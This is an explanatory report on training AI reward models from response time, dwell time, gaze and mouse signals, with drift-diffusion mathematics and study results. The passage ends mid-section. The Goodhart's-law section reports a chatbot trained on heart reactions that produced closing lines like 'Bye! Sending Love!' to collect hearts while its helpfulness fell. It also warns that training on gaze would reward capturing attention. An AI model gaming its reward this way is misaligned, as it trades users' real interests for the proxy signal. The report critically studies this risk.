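# Hesitation, dwell time and gaze as training signals for AI, and their dangers

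## What are hesitation, dwell time and gaze, and why train an AI on them?

Developers mostly teach an AI system what people want by having people pick the better of two answers or press a thumbs-up button, then training the system on many thousands of these judgments. But people also react without being asked. They hesitate before a choice, stay on one page and leave another, and look at some parts of a screen while skipping others. Search engines and recommender systems (the programs that pick the next song, post or video for a user) have learned from such unprompted behaviour, mainly clicks, for more than twenty years. Researchers are now trying to train chatbots and image generators on it too.

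When a person reads two chatbots' answers to the same question side by side and clicks on the better one, usually only that click goes into the training data. For *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) built a website where people made this kind of comparison. About every tenth of a second, they also recorded the position of the mouse pointer and the point on the screen where the person was looking, which software estimated from the webcam picture. Researchers can use such a log to work out how many seconds the person spent on each answer, how far down they read, whether they went back to a passage, how often they switched between answers, and how long they took to click. A laboratory eye tracker could also measure the width of the pupils.

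*Response time* is the time from seeing a set of options to choosing one, and *hesitation* is a long response time. *Dwell time* is how long a person stays on an item such as a page, a video or an answer, whether or not a choice follows. *Gaze* is where the eyes rest and for how long. Researchers use these terms loosely. For instance, *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* (Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues, 2026) uses "dwell time" for the time the eyes spend on an image, which is a measure of gaze.

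Hesitation, dwell time and gaze are forms of implicit feedback, which is information about a person's preferences that comes from behaviour the person did not mean as a rating. Explicit feedback is a judgment that someone gives on purpose. Microsoft's guideline for software designers, *Encourage explicit feedback on individual system outputs*, also distinguishes the two by intention, but not everyone does. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, call the heart emoji in Meta's chatbot an implicit signal, although a user has to hold a finger on the answer and pick the heart.

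### From choices to a reward

The standard way to train a chatbot on human judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of answers and choose one from each pair. The developer then trains a reward model to score the chosen answers higher than the rejected ones. The reward model is usually a language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number. The chatbot then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. People don't read most of these new answers, because the reward model stands in for those who made the original comparisons.

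To get from choices to numbers, developers need an assumption about how the two hang together, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each answer a reward r and makes the probability of a choice depend only on the difference:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the two rewards are equal, the probability of choosing A is 50%. A gap of 1 in favour of A raises it to 73%, and a gap of 2 raises it to 88%. Fitting the reward model means searching for the rewards that make the choices people made as probable as possible.

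### What the clicks leave out

A single choice shows which option a person prefers, but not how strongly. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) gives the example of someone who chooses apples over oranges and bananas over grapes. These choices alone do not show which preference is stronger. Preference strength matters most when outcomes are uncertain. An AI system choosing between a safe, mediocre action and one that usually turns out well but sometimes ends in catastrophe needs an estimate of how much better the good outcome is, because a slight advantage would not justify the risk. Strength also helps a reward model generalize. If a person strongly prefers A to C but only weakly prefers A to B, they must prefer B to C, so nobody has to collect that comparison.

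The Bradley–Terry model recovers strength of preference only indirectly, from how often people choose one option over the other across many similar comparisons. This works poorly when one option is clearly better. A reward gap of 4 makes the better answer win about 98% of the time and a gap of 6 about 99.8%, so it would take hundreds of comparisons to tell the two gaps apart. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, name these nearly one-sided choices as a reason learning from clicks needs so much data. Asking people how strongly they feel takes extra effort, and as Kaufmann and colleagues point out, people are not especially good at judging their own certainty. Response time takes almost no effort to record and does not interrupt anyone.

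The other motive is that users of a deployed chatbot rarely rate anything. Chang and colleagues write that only 1–3% of users give feedback such as a thumbs-up, and much of the case for implicit feedback depends on this figure. They take it from *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training chatbots with users' complaints. The sentence in *DRIFT* that gives the figure cites only a May 2024 blog post on the website of Nebuly, a company that sells tools for collecting feedback on chatbots and so has an interest in ratings looking scarce. AI Accelerator Institute's *How to build your own LLM user feedback loop with Nebuly* (2025), which announces a later talk by a Nebuly employee, puts the share at "less than 1%".

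Better data also show that users rate only a small fraction of their interactions with AI. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) analyzes nine weeks of logs from 372 Google developers who used an in-house coding assistant. The developers rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns (0.6%), and these ratings appeared in 2% of conversations. Han and colleagues report that about 0.1% of the messages in Meta's chatbot receive a heart. These are shares of turns, conversations and messages, so they neither confirm nor refute the 1–3% figure, which is a share of users.

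The ratings are not a random sample, either. *DRIFT* says that people who give ratings often hold extreme opinions. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, warns that its own thumbs-up and thumbs-down data may contain too many very good and very bad exchanges, since users choose when to rate.

What people write next can fill some of the gap left by missing ratings. Nam and colleagues found positive or negative sentiment towards the assistant in about 8% of turns, more than thirteen times as many as carried a rating. About nine turns in ten still had no such sentiment, while every answer that appears on a screen has a dwell time. Response time exists only where somebody chose between options, so it can only help show the strength of a judgment already made. An ordinary chat, with one answer at a time and no rating, provides dwell time, scrolling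 and perhaps gaze.

### Time spent deciding and time spent consuming

Suppose the person with the two chatbots has read both answers, spends ten more seconds on the right-hand one, and then clicks on it. The extra time counts in that answer's favour if the person was reading with interest, but against it if they were wavering, because someone who takes that long to decide probably finds it only a little better than the other.

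Both readings have support. Sawarni and colleagues draw on a long line of psychological research that links quick decisions to strong preferences and slow ones to near-ties. The drift-diffusion model, which treats choice as the gradual build-up of noisy evidence, describes this pattern mathematically. Chang and colleagues start from the opposite rule, that people who like an answer spend longer on it and tend to finish it. The two rules are compatible because the first is about time spent deciding and the second is about time spent consuming. A log of seconds does not distinguish between these uses of time. Chang and colleagues had to estimate which parts of each session users spent filling in ratings or typing the next question, and they excluded those parts from some of their measures.

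The eye-tracking experiment by Papadopoulos and colleagues found both patterns in the same comparisons. Thirty people each saw 60 pairs of AI-generated images, chose one image from each pair with no time limit, and rated their confidence. They looked slightly longer at the image they went on to choose, for 2.30 seconds on average against 2.13 for the other. They also switched between the images more often when they were unsure, 0.38 times a second at low confidence against 0.31 at high confidence.

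Total response time was a weaker guide to confidence than the number of switches. A classifier that used only response time separated confident choices from the rest with 58% accuracy, compared with 66% for the number of switches. Always guessing the more common category would have given 55%. These accuracy figures somewhat exaggerate the difference. On a measure that doesn't depend on where you draw the line between confident and unsure, response time scored 0.66 and switching 0.70, where 0.5 is chance.

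Spending a long time can also be a sign of trouble, since people with a broken program stay until they fix it or give up. In the Google logs, conversations in which developers expressed annoyance lasted about ten turns, compared with six for pleased developers and four for neutral ones.

### Interpreting a judgment and serving as the reward

The stage of training at which a signal is used also matters. Sawarni and colleagues, and Kaufmann and colleagues, use response time only to fit the reward model. The person has already chosen, and the speed of the choice helps to estimate how wide the gap between the options was. After that, the reward model scores the answer or image alone. A chatbot trained against it therefore isn't rewarded for making anyone decide faster. If response time was a poor guide, the damage is that the reward model overestimates some gaps and underestimates others.

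A user's reaction is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what one really wants. According to Goodhart's law, a proxy tends to stop tracking its target once someone optimizes it, as happens when a system is trained to produce the reaction. For example, a heart is a fair sign of a satisfied user until the chatbot is trained to get hearts. Training then reinforces any behavior that gets them, including behavior that has little to do with satisfaction.

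Han and colleagues built a reward model that predicted whether an answer would receive a heart, a reaction users give deliberately, and used it both to evaluate chatbots and to train them. Across ten versions of Meta's chatbot, none directly optimized for hearts, the model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. The team then used it as a reward in training, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. The version with the heaviest weight on hearts received 28% more of them from real users, but its helpfulness score fell. When hearts were weighted too heavily, the chatbot also produced closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The team had noticed that users often give a heart to end a conversation warmly, so a farewell is an easy way to get one.

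Some methods fall between the two uses. Chang and colleagues train chatbots on preferences predicted by a reward model that takes mouse and gaze measurements as input. By their own description, the chatbots learn to write answers that users are more likely to point the mouse at. They did this once, with logs they had already collected. A developer who repeated the process, showing users the new answers each time and training on their reactions, would be rewarding the chatbot for keeping users' mouse and gaze on its answers.

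### How far people control each signal

A person can choose not to click on a heart. Some other reactions are easier to hold back than others, so the signals can be roughly ordered by how much control a person has over them.

Clicks are the most deliberate of these signals. People also scroll on purpose, but they do it to see the next lines and hardly ever to express an opinion. They can control their dwell time too when they have a reason, though it looks less voluntary. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024), 750 people listened to songs in a music player after being given different accounts of what its algorithm learned from. Those told that it learned mainly from likes and dislikes used the buttons 1.9 times as much as those told that it learned mainly from dwell time, and the spread of listening times across songs also differed between the groups.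 Nearly half the participants said they adjusted their behavior in similar ways on the platforms they used themselves. Some skip songs they enjoy to avoid getting too many like them.

Response time is harder to control, mainly because it is hard to decide faster than one can think. People can slow down on purpose, and the best evidence comes from the Implicit Association Test, which infers attitudes from how fast people sort words into categories. *IAT faking indices revisited* reports that researchers consider slowing down the most common way to cheat on the test, and it lists speeding up as another strategy. In *Uninstructed BIAT faking when ego depleted or in normal state*, which used a short form of the test, the experimenters asked people to feign a negative attitude to doping without explaining how. The participants answered more slowly when doping shared a category with things they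 liked, and their scores moved in the intended direction.

People control their eye movements only some of the time. They can look where they choose, but an object that suddenly appears draws their eyes anyway. In *Dual Processes of Oculomotor Capture by Abrupt Onset*, Du, Qi and colleagues (2013) distinguished a fast, brief pull that occurs even when the object is irrelevant from a slower, longer-lasting one that people control. In the visual search task of *Abnormal susceptibility to distracters hinders perception in early stage Parkinson's disease*, people were typically unaware that their eyes had moved towards a distracting object, though according to *The role of attention in eye-movement awareness*, people do notice such errors on some trials.

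Pupil size seems the least voluntary of these signals, but people have some control even over that. In one experiment in *Self-regulating arousal via pupil-based biofeedback*, healthy volunteers could widen and narrow their pupils to some extent using only instructions on mental strategies, and they improved after three days of training with feedback. They knew that someone was measuring their pupils, just as the music listeners knew what the algorithm was supposed to track. A chatbot user who doesn't know that a program is timing each choice has no reason to slow down, even if doing so would be easy.

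## How does decision time reveal the strength of a preference?

If slow decisions are near-ties, people spend the most time on the choices that matter least to them. This is less irrational than it looks, because people don't know in advance how close a choice is, and a small difference takes longer to find than a large one. Krajbich (2026), in *The Drift Diffusion Model*, likens the build-up of evidence in the drift-diffusion model (DDM) to a tug-of-war.

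### Building the model

Suppose someone is choosing between two answers, A and B. The difference between the answers' rewards, r = r(A) − r(B), is positive if the person prefers A. Sawarni and colleagues use the version below.

The person keeps a running total of evidence, which starts at zero. Noticing evidence for A raises it, and noticing evidence for B lowers it. The total rises by an average of r per unit of time, a rate called the drift. A drift of zero means the evidence favours neither answer.

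The pieces of evidence vary around that average. A person who prefers A may happen to notice its one clumsy sentence first. The model represents this variation as random noise, so that the total after time t is

E(t) = r·t + B(t)

where B(t) is a random wander with mean zero and variance t, known as Brownian motion.

The person decides when the total reaches one of two boundaries, choosing A at +a and B at −a. The boundary a is the amount of net evidence they require, and researchers interpret it as caution. Noise sometimes pushes the total to the wrong boundary, so people occasionally choose the answer they like less. A higher boundary makes these errors rarer but decisions slower.

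The recorded response time also includes the time a person takes to take in the options before weighing them and to move a hand to the button afterward. The model adds this non-decision time as a separate quantity. The formulas below describe only the time spent weighing.

### From the drift to choices and times

Under these assumptions, the drift and the boundary fix both how often the person chooses A and how long they take on average:

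P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2ar))

mean decision time = a·tanh(ar) / r, or a² when r = 0

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function that rises almost in a straight line near zero and levels off at 1. The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with a reward gap of 2ar, so someone who records only the choices gets the same model that developers already use.

The second formula follows from the first. Code each choice as Y = +1 for A and Y = −1 for B. The total ends at +a or −a, so its average end point is a times the average of Y, which works out at a·tanh(ar). Noise cancels out on average, so the average end point must also equal the drift multiplied by the mean time. Setting the two equal gives the formula for the mean time. It also gives a way to measure the drift. With a = 1,

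r = mean of Y / mean decision time

This is the formula for speed, distance divided by time. It holds only when the average choice is divided by the average time. Dividing each choice by its own time and then averaging the results would overestimate the drift, because very quick choices would count for far too much.

The table evaluates the formulas at a = 1. Its last column gives the number of comparisons without decision times needed to estimate r as precisely as one comparison with its decision time. These numbers follow from Sawarni and colleagues' formulas for the statistical error of an estimated reward, applied to the case where people repeat the same comparison many times.

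| Drift r | Probability of choosing A | Mean decision time | Comparisons without times needed to match one with its time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.33 | 34 |

The rows for r = 2 and r = 3 correspond to the Bradley–Terry gaps of 4 and 6, which are hard to distinguish from choices alone because nearly all clicks go to A in both cases. But the mean decision time falls by about 31% from r = 2 to r = 3, because clicks keep getting faster as the preference gets stronger.

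The variance of an estimate from choices alone is proportional to cosh²(r), which grows exponentially with the strength of the preference. When decision times are included, the variance is proportional to r/tanh(r), which grows roughly linearly. At an exact tie, the times add no information. The mean time peaks there, so a small change in r barely affects it, and a time alone never shows which option the person prefers.

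The last column is a best case, because it assumes that the model is right and that the researcher knows both the boundary and the non-decision time. The boundary matters a good deal. A cautious person with r = 1 and a = 2 chooses A 98% of the time, exactly as often as a less cautious person with r = 2 and a = 1, but takes four times as long (1.93 units against 0.48). Nobody could tell them apart from their choices alone, and anyone who assumed they had the same boundary would misjudge at least one of them.

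### From memory research to snack foods

The idea of adding up evidence to a threshold comes from statistics. In 1945 Abraham Wald described a procedure for deciding between two hypotheses with as little data as possible, and cognitive scientists later applied it to people. One obstacle, in Krajbich's account, was the basic model's prediction that wrong choices take exactly as long as right ones, which they seldom do in real data. Roger Ratcliff solved this in a 1978 paper on memory by letting the drift vary from one trial to the next, which produces the slow errors that experimenters usually see. Neuroscientists then recorded neurons that control eye movements in monkeys judging which way dots moved on a screen. The neurons' activity rose faster when more of the dots moved together, and reached about the same level just before each decision.

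Choices based on preference differ from those tasks, in which there is a right answer and the experimenter controls how strong the evidence is. Milosavljevic, Malmaud and colleagues (2010), in *The Drift Diffusion Model can account for the accuracy and reaction time*, wrote that to their knowledge nobody had tested the DDM on choices of this kind. They asked eight students who had not eaten for three hours to rate 50 snacks on a five-point scale. Each student then chose between pairs of snacks by looking left or right, 750 times without time pressure and 750 times as fast as possible. At the end, they had to eat the snack they had chosen on one randomly picked trial, so they had a reason to choose honestly.

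Without time pressure, the average response time fell from 616 milliseconds when the two ratings were one point apart to 517 when they were four points apart. Under time pressure it fell only from 433 to 401. The estimated drift rose almost linearly with the difference in ratings, which is what allows a researcher building a reward model to treat the drift as a difference in reward. The students' estimated boundary was about 40% lower under time pressure, while the effect of the ratings on the drift stayed the same. This is consistent with interpreting the boundary as caution.

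This is a small test, with eight participants and four sizes of rating gap. Without time pressure, the students took 574 milliseconds on average. The fitted model put non-decision time at about 379 milliseconds, which leaves only about 195 for the decision. An error of 50 milliseconds in the non-decision time would change the estimated decision time by about a quarter.

### Inferring preferences from the clock

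Inferring a strong preference from a fast choice is harder than showing that strong preferences produce fast choices, because many other things affect speed. *Revealed strength of preference* (Konovalov and Krajbich, 2019) tested this inference. In its example, Anne and Bob both turn down $25 today for $40 in two weeks. Anne decides in 5 seconds and Bob in 10, so Anne is probably more patient.

Konovalov and Krajbich began one experiment by asking 61 people whether they would accept a coin flip that wins $12 or loses $7.50. Forty-four declined. That choice alone doesn't distinguish between them, but their response times were related to their loss aversion (how much more heavily they weigh losses than gains), estimated from all 30 of each person's choices. People who took longer to decline tended to be less loss-averse, with a rank correlation of 0.43. Among the 17 who accepted, the correlation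 was similar at 0.41, but with so few people it could easily be chance. A single response time therefore provides a lot of information for one decision, but far too little to estimate any one person's loss aversion reliably.

They also tried to estimate preferences from decision times alone, using data on risky bets, delayed payments and sharing money with a stranger. Their best method was to take the slowest tenth of each person's choices, work out what preferences would have made each one an exact tie, and average the results. These estimates correlated with the ones from choices at between 0.44 and 0.71. Fitting a DDM to all the times, with the same boundary for everyone, did worse, at 0.36 to 0.57.

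Slow choices are so useful here because they occur almost only when the options are nearly tied. Fast choices occur at any strength of preference, since noise can carry the total to a boundary early, so one quick click is weak evidence of a strong preference. The advantage in the table at r = 3 comes from averaging over many comparisons, which reduces the effect of occasional fast choices caused by noise.

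Some of their participants answered every question twice, so the link between decision time and preference strength can be checked without a model. If a slow choice signals a weak preference, people should change their minds about it more often. In the betting experiment, the choices that people later reversed had taken 2.36 seconds the first time, against 1.4 seconds for those they repeated. With delayed payments the gap was smaller, 1.36 seconds against 1.17. Slow choices were still less stable after Konovalov and Krajbich controlled for their estimate of how close the options were, so decision time carried information that the fitted preferences did not capture. This gives some support to using decision times to give less weight to doubtful labels.

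Choices in these experiments took one to three seconds on average, and Konovalov and Krajbich warn that the results may not carry over to slower, more complex decisions. Comparing two long chatbot answers is such a decision.

*Learning Preferences and User Engagement Using Choice and Time Data* (Wang and Zaman, 2016) comes closer to the conditions under which AI companies collect judgments. Wang and Zaman ran online polls with 42 supervised students and 164 unsupervised workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs. Participants chose between well-known people, films or places. The students took about two seconds to choose between the mathematicians Gauss and L'Hôpital, and 89% of them picked Gauss. They took 4.5 seconds to choose between *Titanic* and *The Godfather*, and split 59% to 41%.

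The workers were faster than the students on average (2.1 seconds against 3.2), and their choices were closer to random. The link between speed and agreement was also weaker among them. Wang and Zaman report the correlation inconsistently (0.84 and 0.74 for the students, 0.55 and 0.35 for the workers), but it is higher for the students either way. They attribute the difference to the workers' low engagement. In the DDM, a low boundary would produce the same fast and erratic choices, and anyone who assumed the same boundary for everybody would mistake the workers' haste for strong preference.

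Decision times are useful to a developer in practice if they help predict choices the model has not seen. In *Improving out-of-sample predictions using response times*, Clithero (2018) found in two experiments that a drift-diffusion model (DDM) fitted to choices and times predicted new choices better than a logistic model, the standard method for analyzing choices alone.

### What times reveal without a model of the noise

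Everything so far assumes a particular kind of noise. Economists who study choice routinely make similar assumptions, usually without being able to check them. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) starts from the fact, long known to specialists, that if the noise can take any form, the frequencies of people's choices reveal nothing about their preferences, not even which option they like better.

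Their example is a choice between a sure payment of 1 and a lottery with a one in twenty chance of paying 20. The person's appetite for risk varies from one occasion to the next. They take the sure payment 60% of the time, but its advantage in utility (the economists' word for what this report calls reward) is never more than 0.83. On other occasions the lottery's advantage is as large as 2.31. Averaged over all occasions, the lottery is better by 0.05. An analyst who assumes symmetric noise, as the Bradley–Terry model does, would conclude that the person prefers the sure payment.

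Response times can guard against this mistake, given one assumption: the larger the difference in utility at the moment of choice, the faster the choice. The analyst doesn't need to know how much faster. Let p be the probability of choosing A, F_A(t) the share of A choices that take no longer than t, and F_B(t) the same for B. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that A's average utility is at least as high as B's if

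F_B(t) ≤ [p / (1 − p)] · F_A(t) for every t

If the person chooses A at least as often as B among choices made within one second, within two seconds, and within every other possible time limit, they prefer A or are indifferent. The proof works because A is then chosen at least half the time overall. B could have the higher average utility only if the choices for B reflected unusually large differences in utility, and such differences would produce a cluster of very fast choices for B.

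In the lottery example, the fastest choices would all be for the lottery, so the condition fails for the sure payment. It also fails for the lottery, because people choose the lottery less often overall. The method therefore identifies no preference, which is better than identifying the wrong one.

This caution loses little information if the usual models are right. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that the condition holds for the option with the higher drift whenever a drift-diffusion model (DDM) produced the data, even if the decision boundaries narrow over time. The same is true of the standard economic models with symmetric noise, provided that choices get faster as the difference in utility grows. Random variation in the times from other sources doesn't invalidate the result, as long as it is unrelated to the options. The theorem does not cover cases where people slow down for reasons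 that depend on the options, for instance because one answer is harder to read.

The theorem also gives only the direction of a preference, but stronger assumptions about the noise let the analyst infer more. Suppose the noise is symmetric, and a person usually chooses C over both A and B but takes longer to choose it over A. Then A is the closer rival to C, and the person should prefer A to B, although nobody has seen them choose between the two. The comparison uses a specific percentile of the decision times for each pair, not the mean or median. If the person chooses C over A with probability p, the relevant time is the one within which a share (1 − p)/p of those choices fall. For p = 0.8, that is the 25th percentile. If the noise also has the same shape for every pair, the analyst can predict the exact probability that the person would choose A over B.

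Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani (2024), in *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times*, tested the approach on two datasets of choices between gambles, where it predicted new choices better than standard methods that fit a utility function. The approach's main drawback for training AI is that it needs repeated choices between the same two options to get the whole distribution of response times, whereas people who label a chatbot's outputs mostly see different pairs.

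### A general estimator

Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, pool the data from different pairs and estimate how strong the preferences are. They start from the same ratio as before, the mean choice divided by the mean time. A model with adjustable parameters takes in a description of the two options and outputs a guess g for that ratio. After each choice z (+1 or −1) with time t, the model incurs a loss of

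(t/2)·g² − z·g

This loss, averaged over many choices between the same two options, is smallest when g equals the mean of z divided by the mean of t. Minimizing the average loss over all pairs therefore pushes the guess for each pair towards that pair's ratio, without dividing any single choice by its own time.

The method requires only that some setting of the parameters gives the right ratio for each pair, not the full distribution of response times, so it can be used where the standard approach, maximum likelihood, is impractical. For instance, if people begin each decision leaning randomly one way or the other, the likelihood formula becomes unmanageable. The ratio stays the same as long as the leanings average out to zero, because the average distance covered is still the drift multiplied by the mean time. Echenique and colleagues also apply the method to race models, in which each option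 gathers its own evidence and the first to reach the threshold wins.

When the boundary is unknown, the ratio gives r/a and choices alone give the product of a and r, so together they determine both r and a. The cautious person from the earlier example (r = 1, a = 2) and the less cautious one (r = 2, a = 1) have the same product, 2, but their ratios are 0.5 and 2. Decision times can therefore separate strength of preference from caution, provided that the boundary is the same across the comparisons used in the estimate.

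For a DDM whose drift is a weighted sum of the options' features, Echenique and colleagues prove that the expected squared error of the estimated drift shrinks at least in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of choices. With a hundred times as much data, the bound on the squared error is a hundred times smaller, and the typical error is about ten times smaller. They note that logistic regression on choices alone also achieves a rate of order 1/n, but the constant multiplying 1/n is different. For choices alone, it depends on how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and that curvature shrinks exponentially as preferences get stronger, for the reason the table showed. In the bound for choices with times, the constant grows only polynomially with the size of the weights.

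The 1/n guarantee also does not cover the reward models that developers use, which are neural networks rather than weighted sums. For a simple class of nonlinear models, Echenique and colleagues obtain a slower rate of log(n)/√n for the gap between a model's loss on its training data and on new data. Training may also fail to find the best solution.

They tested the estimator on existing data from 100 people, each of whom had made about 141 choices between some money now and ten dollars later. They fitted a separate model to each person's first 100 choices and predicted the rest. The DDM got 6.3% of those choices wrong with decision times and 7.5% without them, while a race model got 12.2% wrong. Adding times prevented about one error per 80 choices. There was little room for a larger improvement, since the DDM without times correctly predicted more than nine choices in ten.

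The predictions of response times were less convincing than they look, because about 95% of the observed times fell within one standard deviation of the predicted mean, when only about 80% should in a basic DDM. The fitted model apparently overestimated how much people's times vary. For almost 90% of participants, the estimate that used response times also implied more patience than the estimate from choices alone.

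## Does response time make better reward models?

Response times help fairly consistently in simulations, but the evidence from real people is thinner. People's recorded times slightly improved estimates of their preferences about money and food. They did not help when researchers trained a reward model on comparisons of chatbot answers. In every test, it matters whether people or a computer produced the times, because a computer that generates them with the drift-diffusion model (DDM) makes the methods' main assumption true by construction.

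### Finding a favourite against the clock

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses response times in a bandit problem, in which a program chooses what to ask and learns from each answer. The program shows a person a series of paired options and has a fixed number of seconds to find the person's favourite. One example is an online shop that offers products one at a time, to buy or to skip. People skip nearly everything, so their choices hardly vary and reveal little about how much they dislike each product, but how quickly they skip does vary.

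The program represents each option as a list of features and models its reward as a weighted sum of them, hence "linear" in the title. To find the weights, it collects several answers to the same pair, coded +1 or −1, and divides the average answer by the average decision time. As in the DDM formulas, this ratio equals the drift divided by the boundary. An ordinary linear regression then fits the weights to the ratios from all the pairs. The boundary's value isn't needed, because dividing every reward by the same number doesn't change which option has the highest reward.

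A program that uses only choices could concentrate on near-ties, where choices vary most. But near-ties aren't known in advance, and people take longest to decide them, so they use up more of the available time. Decision times make the easy pairs informative too, and people answer those quickly.

Li and colleagues tested this with three published datasets of food choices, from 31, 39 and 42 people. They fitted a DDM to each person's choices and response times, then used the fitted models to simulate answers and response times for the program's questions. All the data the program learned from was therefore simulated. In all three datasets, the program picked the wrong favourite less often when it used response times than when it used choices alone.

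The method did about as well without subtracting non-decision time from the response times. This is probably because a constant delay shrinks the estimated gaps between options but leaves their order much the same, and finding a favourite only requires the order. Li and colleagues warn that response times from crowdworkers may be less reliable because their attention wanders.

### Learning from pairs that people see once

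The method has to average several answers to the same pair, and most pairs in a chatbot's training data have only one or a few. Sawarni and colleagues wanted a method that works with a single answer per pair and with neural networks as well as weighted sums. With the boundary set to 1, the average choice equals the reward gap multiplied by the average decision time. An obvious approach is therefore to look for the reward gap r that minimizes

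(Y − r(X)·t(X))²

averaged over the data. Here X is the pair, Y is the choice (+1 or −1), and t(X) is the average decision time for that pair. With one answer per pair, nobody knows that average, so a second model has to predict it, and its errors pass straight into the reward. If the predicted time is 10% too long, the estimated reward gap comes out 9% too small, because the loss depends only on the product of the two.

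Their solution adds a correction:

(Y − ρ(X)·(T − t(X)) − r(X)·t(X))²

T is the time the person actually took, and ρ(X) is a rough first estimate of the reward gap, for instance from choices alone. The correction uses the difference between actual and predicted times to offset mistakes in the prediction. With unlimited data, the error that remains in the estimated reward gap is

(r₀ − ρ)·(t₀ − t) / t

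where r₀ and t₀ are the true values. The errors of the two preliminary estimates multiply, so the result is good if both are roughly right, and exact if either one is. In the example above, suppose that the rough reward gap is also 20% too small. The final estimate is then about 2% too small instead of 9%.

Statisticians call a loss Neyman-orthogonal, after Jerzy Neyman, when small errors in the preliminary estimates have no first-order effect on the quantity of interest. Sawarni and colleagues prove that with such a loss, if the preliminary estimates are reasonably accurate, the reward model learns essentially as fast as if it had the true average time for every pair.

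The correction deals with errors in the predicted times, but not with errors in the recorded ones. Sawarni and colleagues argue that misjudging the non-decision time also has only a second-order effect, but this looks wrong. If all recorded times are too long by the same amount, a model trained on them will predict times that are too long by that amount. The difference T − t then stays the same, so the correction doesn't remove the error, and the method divides the average choice by too long a time. At a drift of 2, where the average decision time is 0.48, an unnoticed extra 0.05 makes the estimate about 9% too small. At a drift of 3 it is 13% too small, so estimates of the strongest preferences shrink the most.

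As with repeated comparisons, response times help most when one option is far better than the other. People then choose that option nearly every time, so the error from learning on choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards.

Sawarni and colleagues tested the method only on simulated choices and times. In one experiment, a randomly generated neural network served as the true reward, and a DDM produced the answers to 2,000 pairs. The reward models were not given the boundary. The table shows the error of the learned reward and the regret, which is the reward lost by picking the worse option of a new pair.

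| | Choices only | Times, simple loss | Times, corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, boundary 0.5 | 13.1 | 10.3 | 9.3 |
| Squared error, boundary 2.5 | 20.2 | 13.2 | 10.1 |
| Regret, boundary 0.5 | 0.298 | 0.254 | 0.254 |
| Regret, boundary 2.5 | 0.376 | 0.317 | 0.309 |

Using response times reduced the regret by 15–18%, and the simple loss achieved nearly all of that reduction. The correction mainly improved estimates of how large the rewards are, so it is most useful when their size matters, as in weighing a risky action against a safe one.

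The image experiment is closer to practice, but it also lacks human response times. Sawarni and colleagues used Pick-a-Pic, a collection of about 500,000 AI-generated images with their prompts, and treated the scores from PickScore, an existing reward model for images, as the true rewards. They then simulated choices and response times by running a DDM on the difference between two images' scores. A neural network trained with the corrected loss recovered these scores with less error and less regret than one trained on choices alone or with the simple loss. The method can evidently handle a complicated reward, but the experiment does not test whether people hesitate over images in the way the DDM predicts.

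### Annotators who disagree

The methods described so far assume either one reward for everybody or a separate one for each person the program questions. Developers usually pool the choices of many annotators, often without recording who made which. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) ask whether developers can infer the group's average preference from such data.

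Choices alone cannot show which answer a group prefers on average. Suppose that 70% of annotators prefer answer A with a drift of 1, and 30% prefer answer B with a drift of 3. On average B is ahead by 0.2, because the minority feels much more strongly. With a boundary of 1, however, A receives 62% of the clicks, and a Bradley–Terry model fitted to them gives A the higher reward. Collecting more clicks wouldn't help, because a group in which everyone slightly prefers A, with a drift of 0.24, would also give A 62%, even though its average preference is the opposite.

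Decision times distinguish these groups. In the divided group, clicks on A take 0.76 units on average and clicks on B only 0.43, because most clicks on B come from people with a strong preference. In the uniform group, clicks on either option average 0.98 units.

Dividing the average choice by the average time, as Li and colleagues do for each pair, would still give the wrong answer here. The result is 0.37 in favour of A, because the sign of the ratio always follows the majority. Echenique and colleagues instead weight each choice by a function of its own time and then take the average. They prove that exactly one smooth weighting gives the right average for every possible mix of annotators. For fast choices it is close to

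b/t − 1/b

where b is the boundary and t is the decision time. With b = 1, a choice made in 0.1 units has a weight of 9. The weight falls to 2 at a third of a unit and 0.16 at one unit, and at two units it is almost zero.

The weighting requires the boundary, the amount of evidence a person needs before choosing. The method estimates it from the same data, using the frequency of very fast choices, which become rarer as the boundary gets higher. This estimate improves only slowly with more data. Both the weighting and the boundary estimate depend heavily on the fastest clicks, so accidental clicks could badly distort the results.

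The method also assumes that all annotators have the same boundary. If the 30% who chose B answered quickly only because they were less careful, it would overestimate the strength of their preference. Echenique and colleagues acknowledge that caution may differ between annotators and change over time. The assumption is hard to drop because averaging preferences requires a common scale for how strongly different people feel, and this method derives that scale from response times.

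In simulations, the Bradley–Terry model's error stopped falling after a certain point, even with more data, while the new method's error kept shrinking. Echenique and colleagues also tested the method on real choices and response times, using a dataset on which three of them had tried their earlier estimator. In it, 98 people made 13,793 choices between money now and ten dollars later. The researchers first estimated each person's preferences from that person's own choices and averaged the results. Then they removed the identities and tried to recover this average from up to 5,000 anonymous choices.

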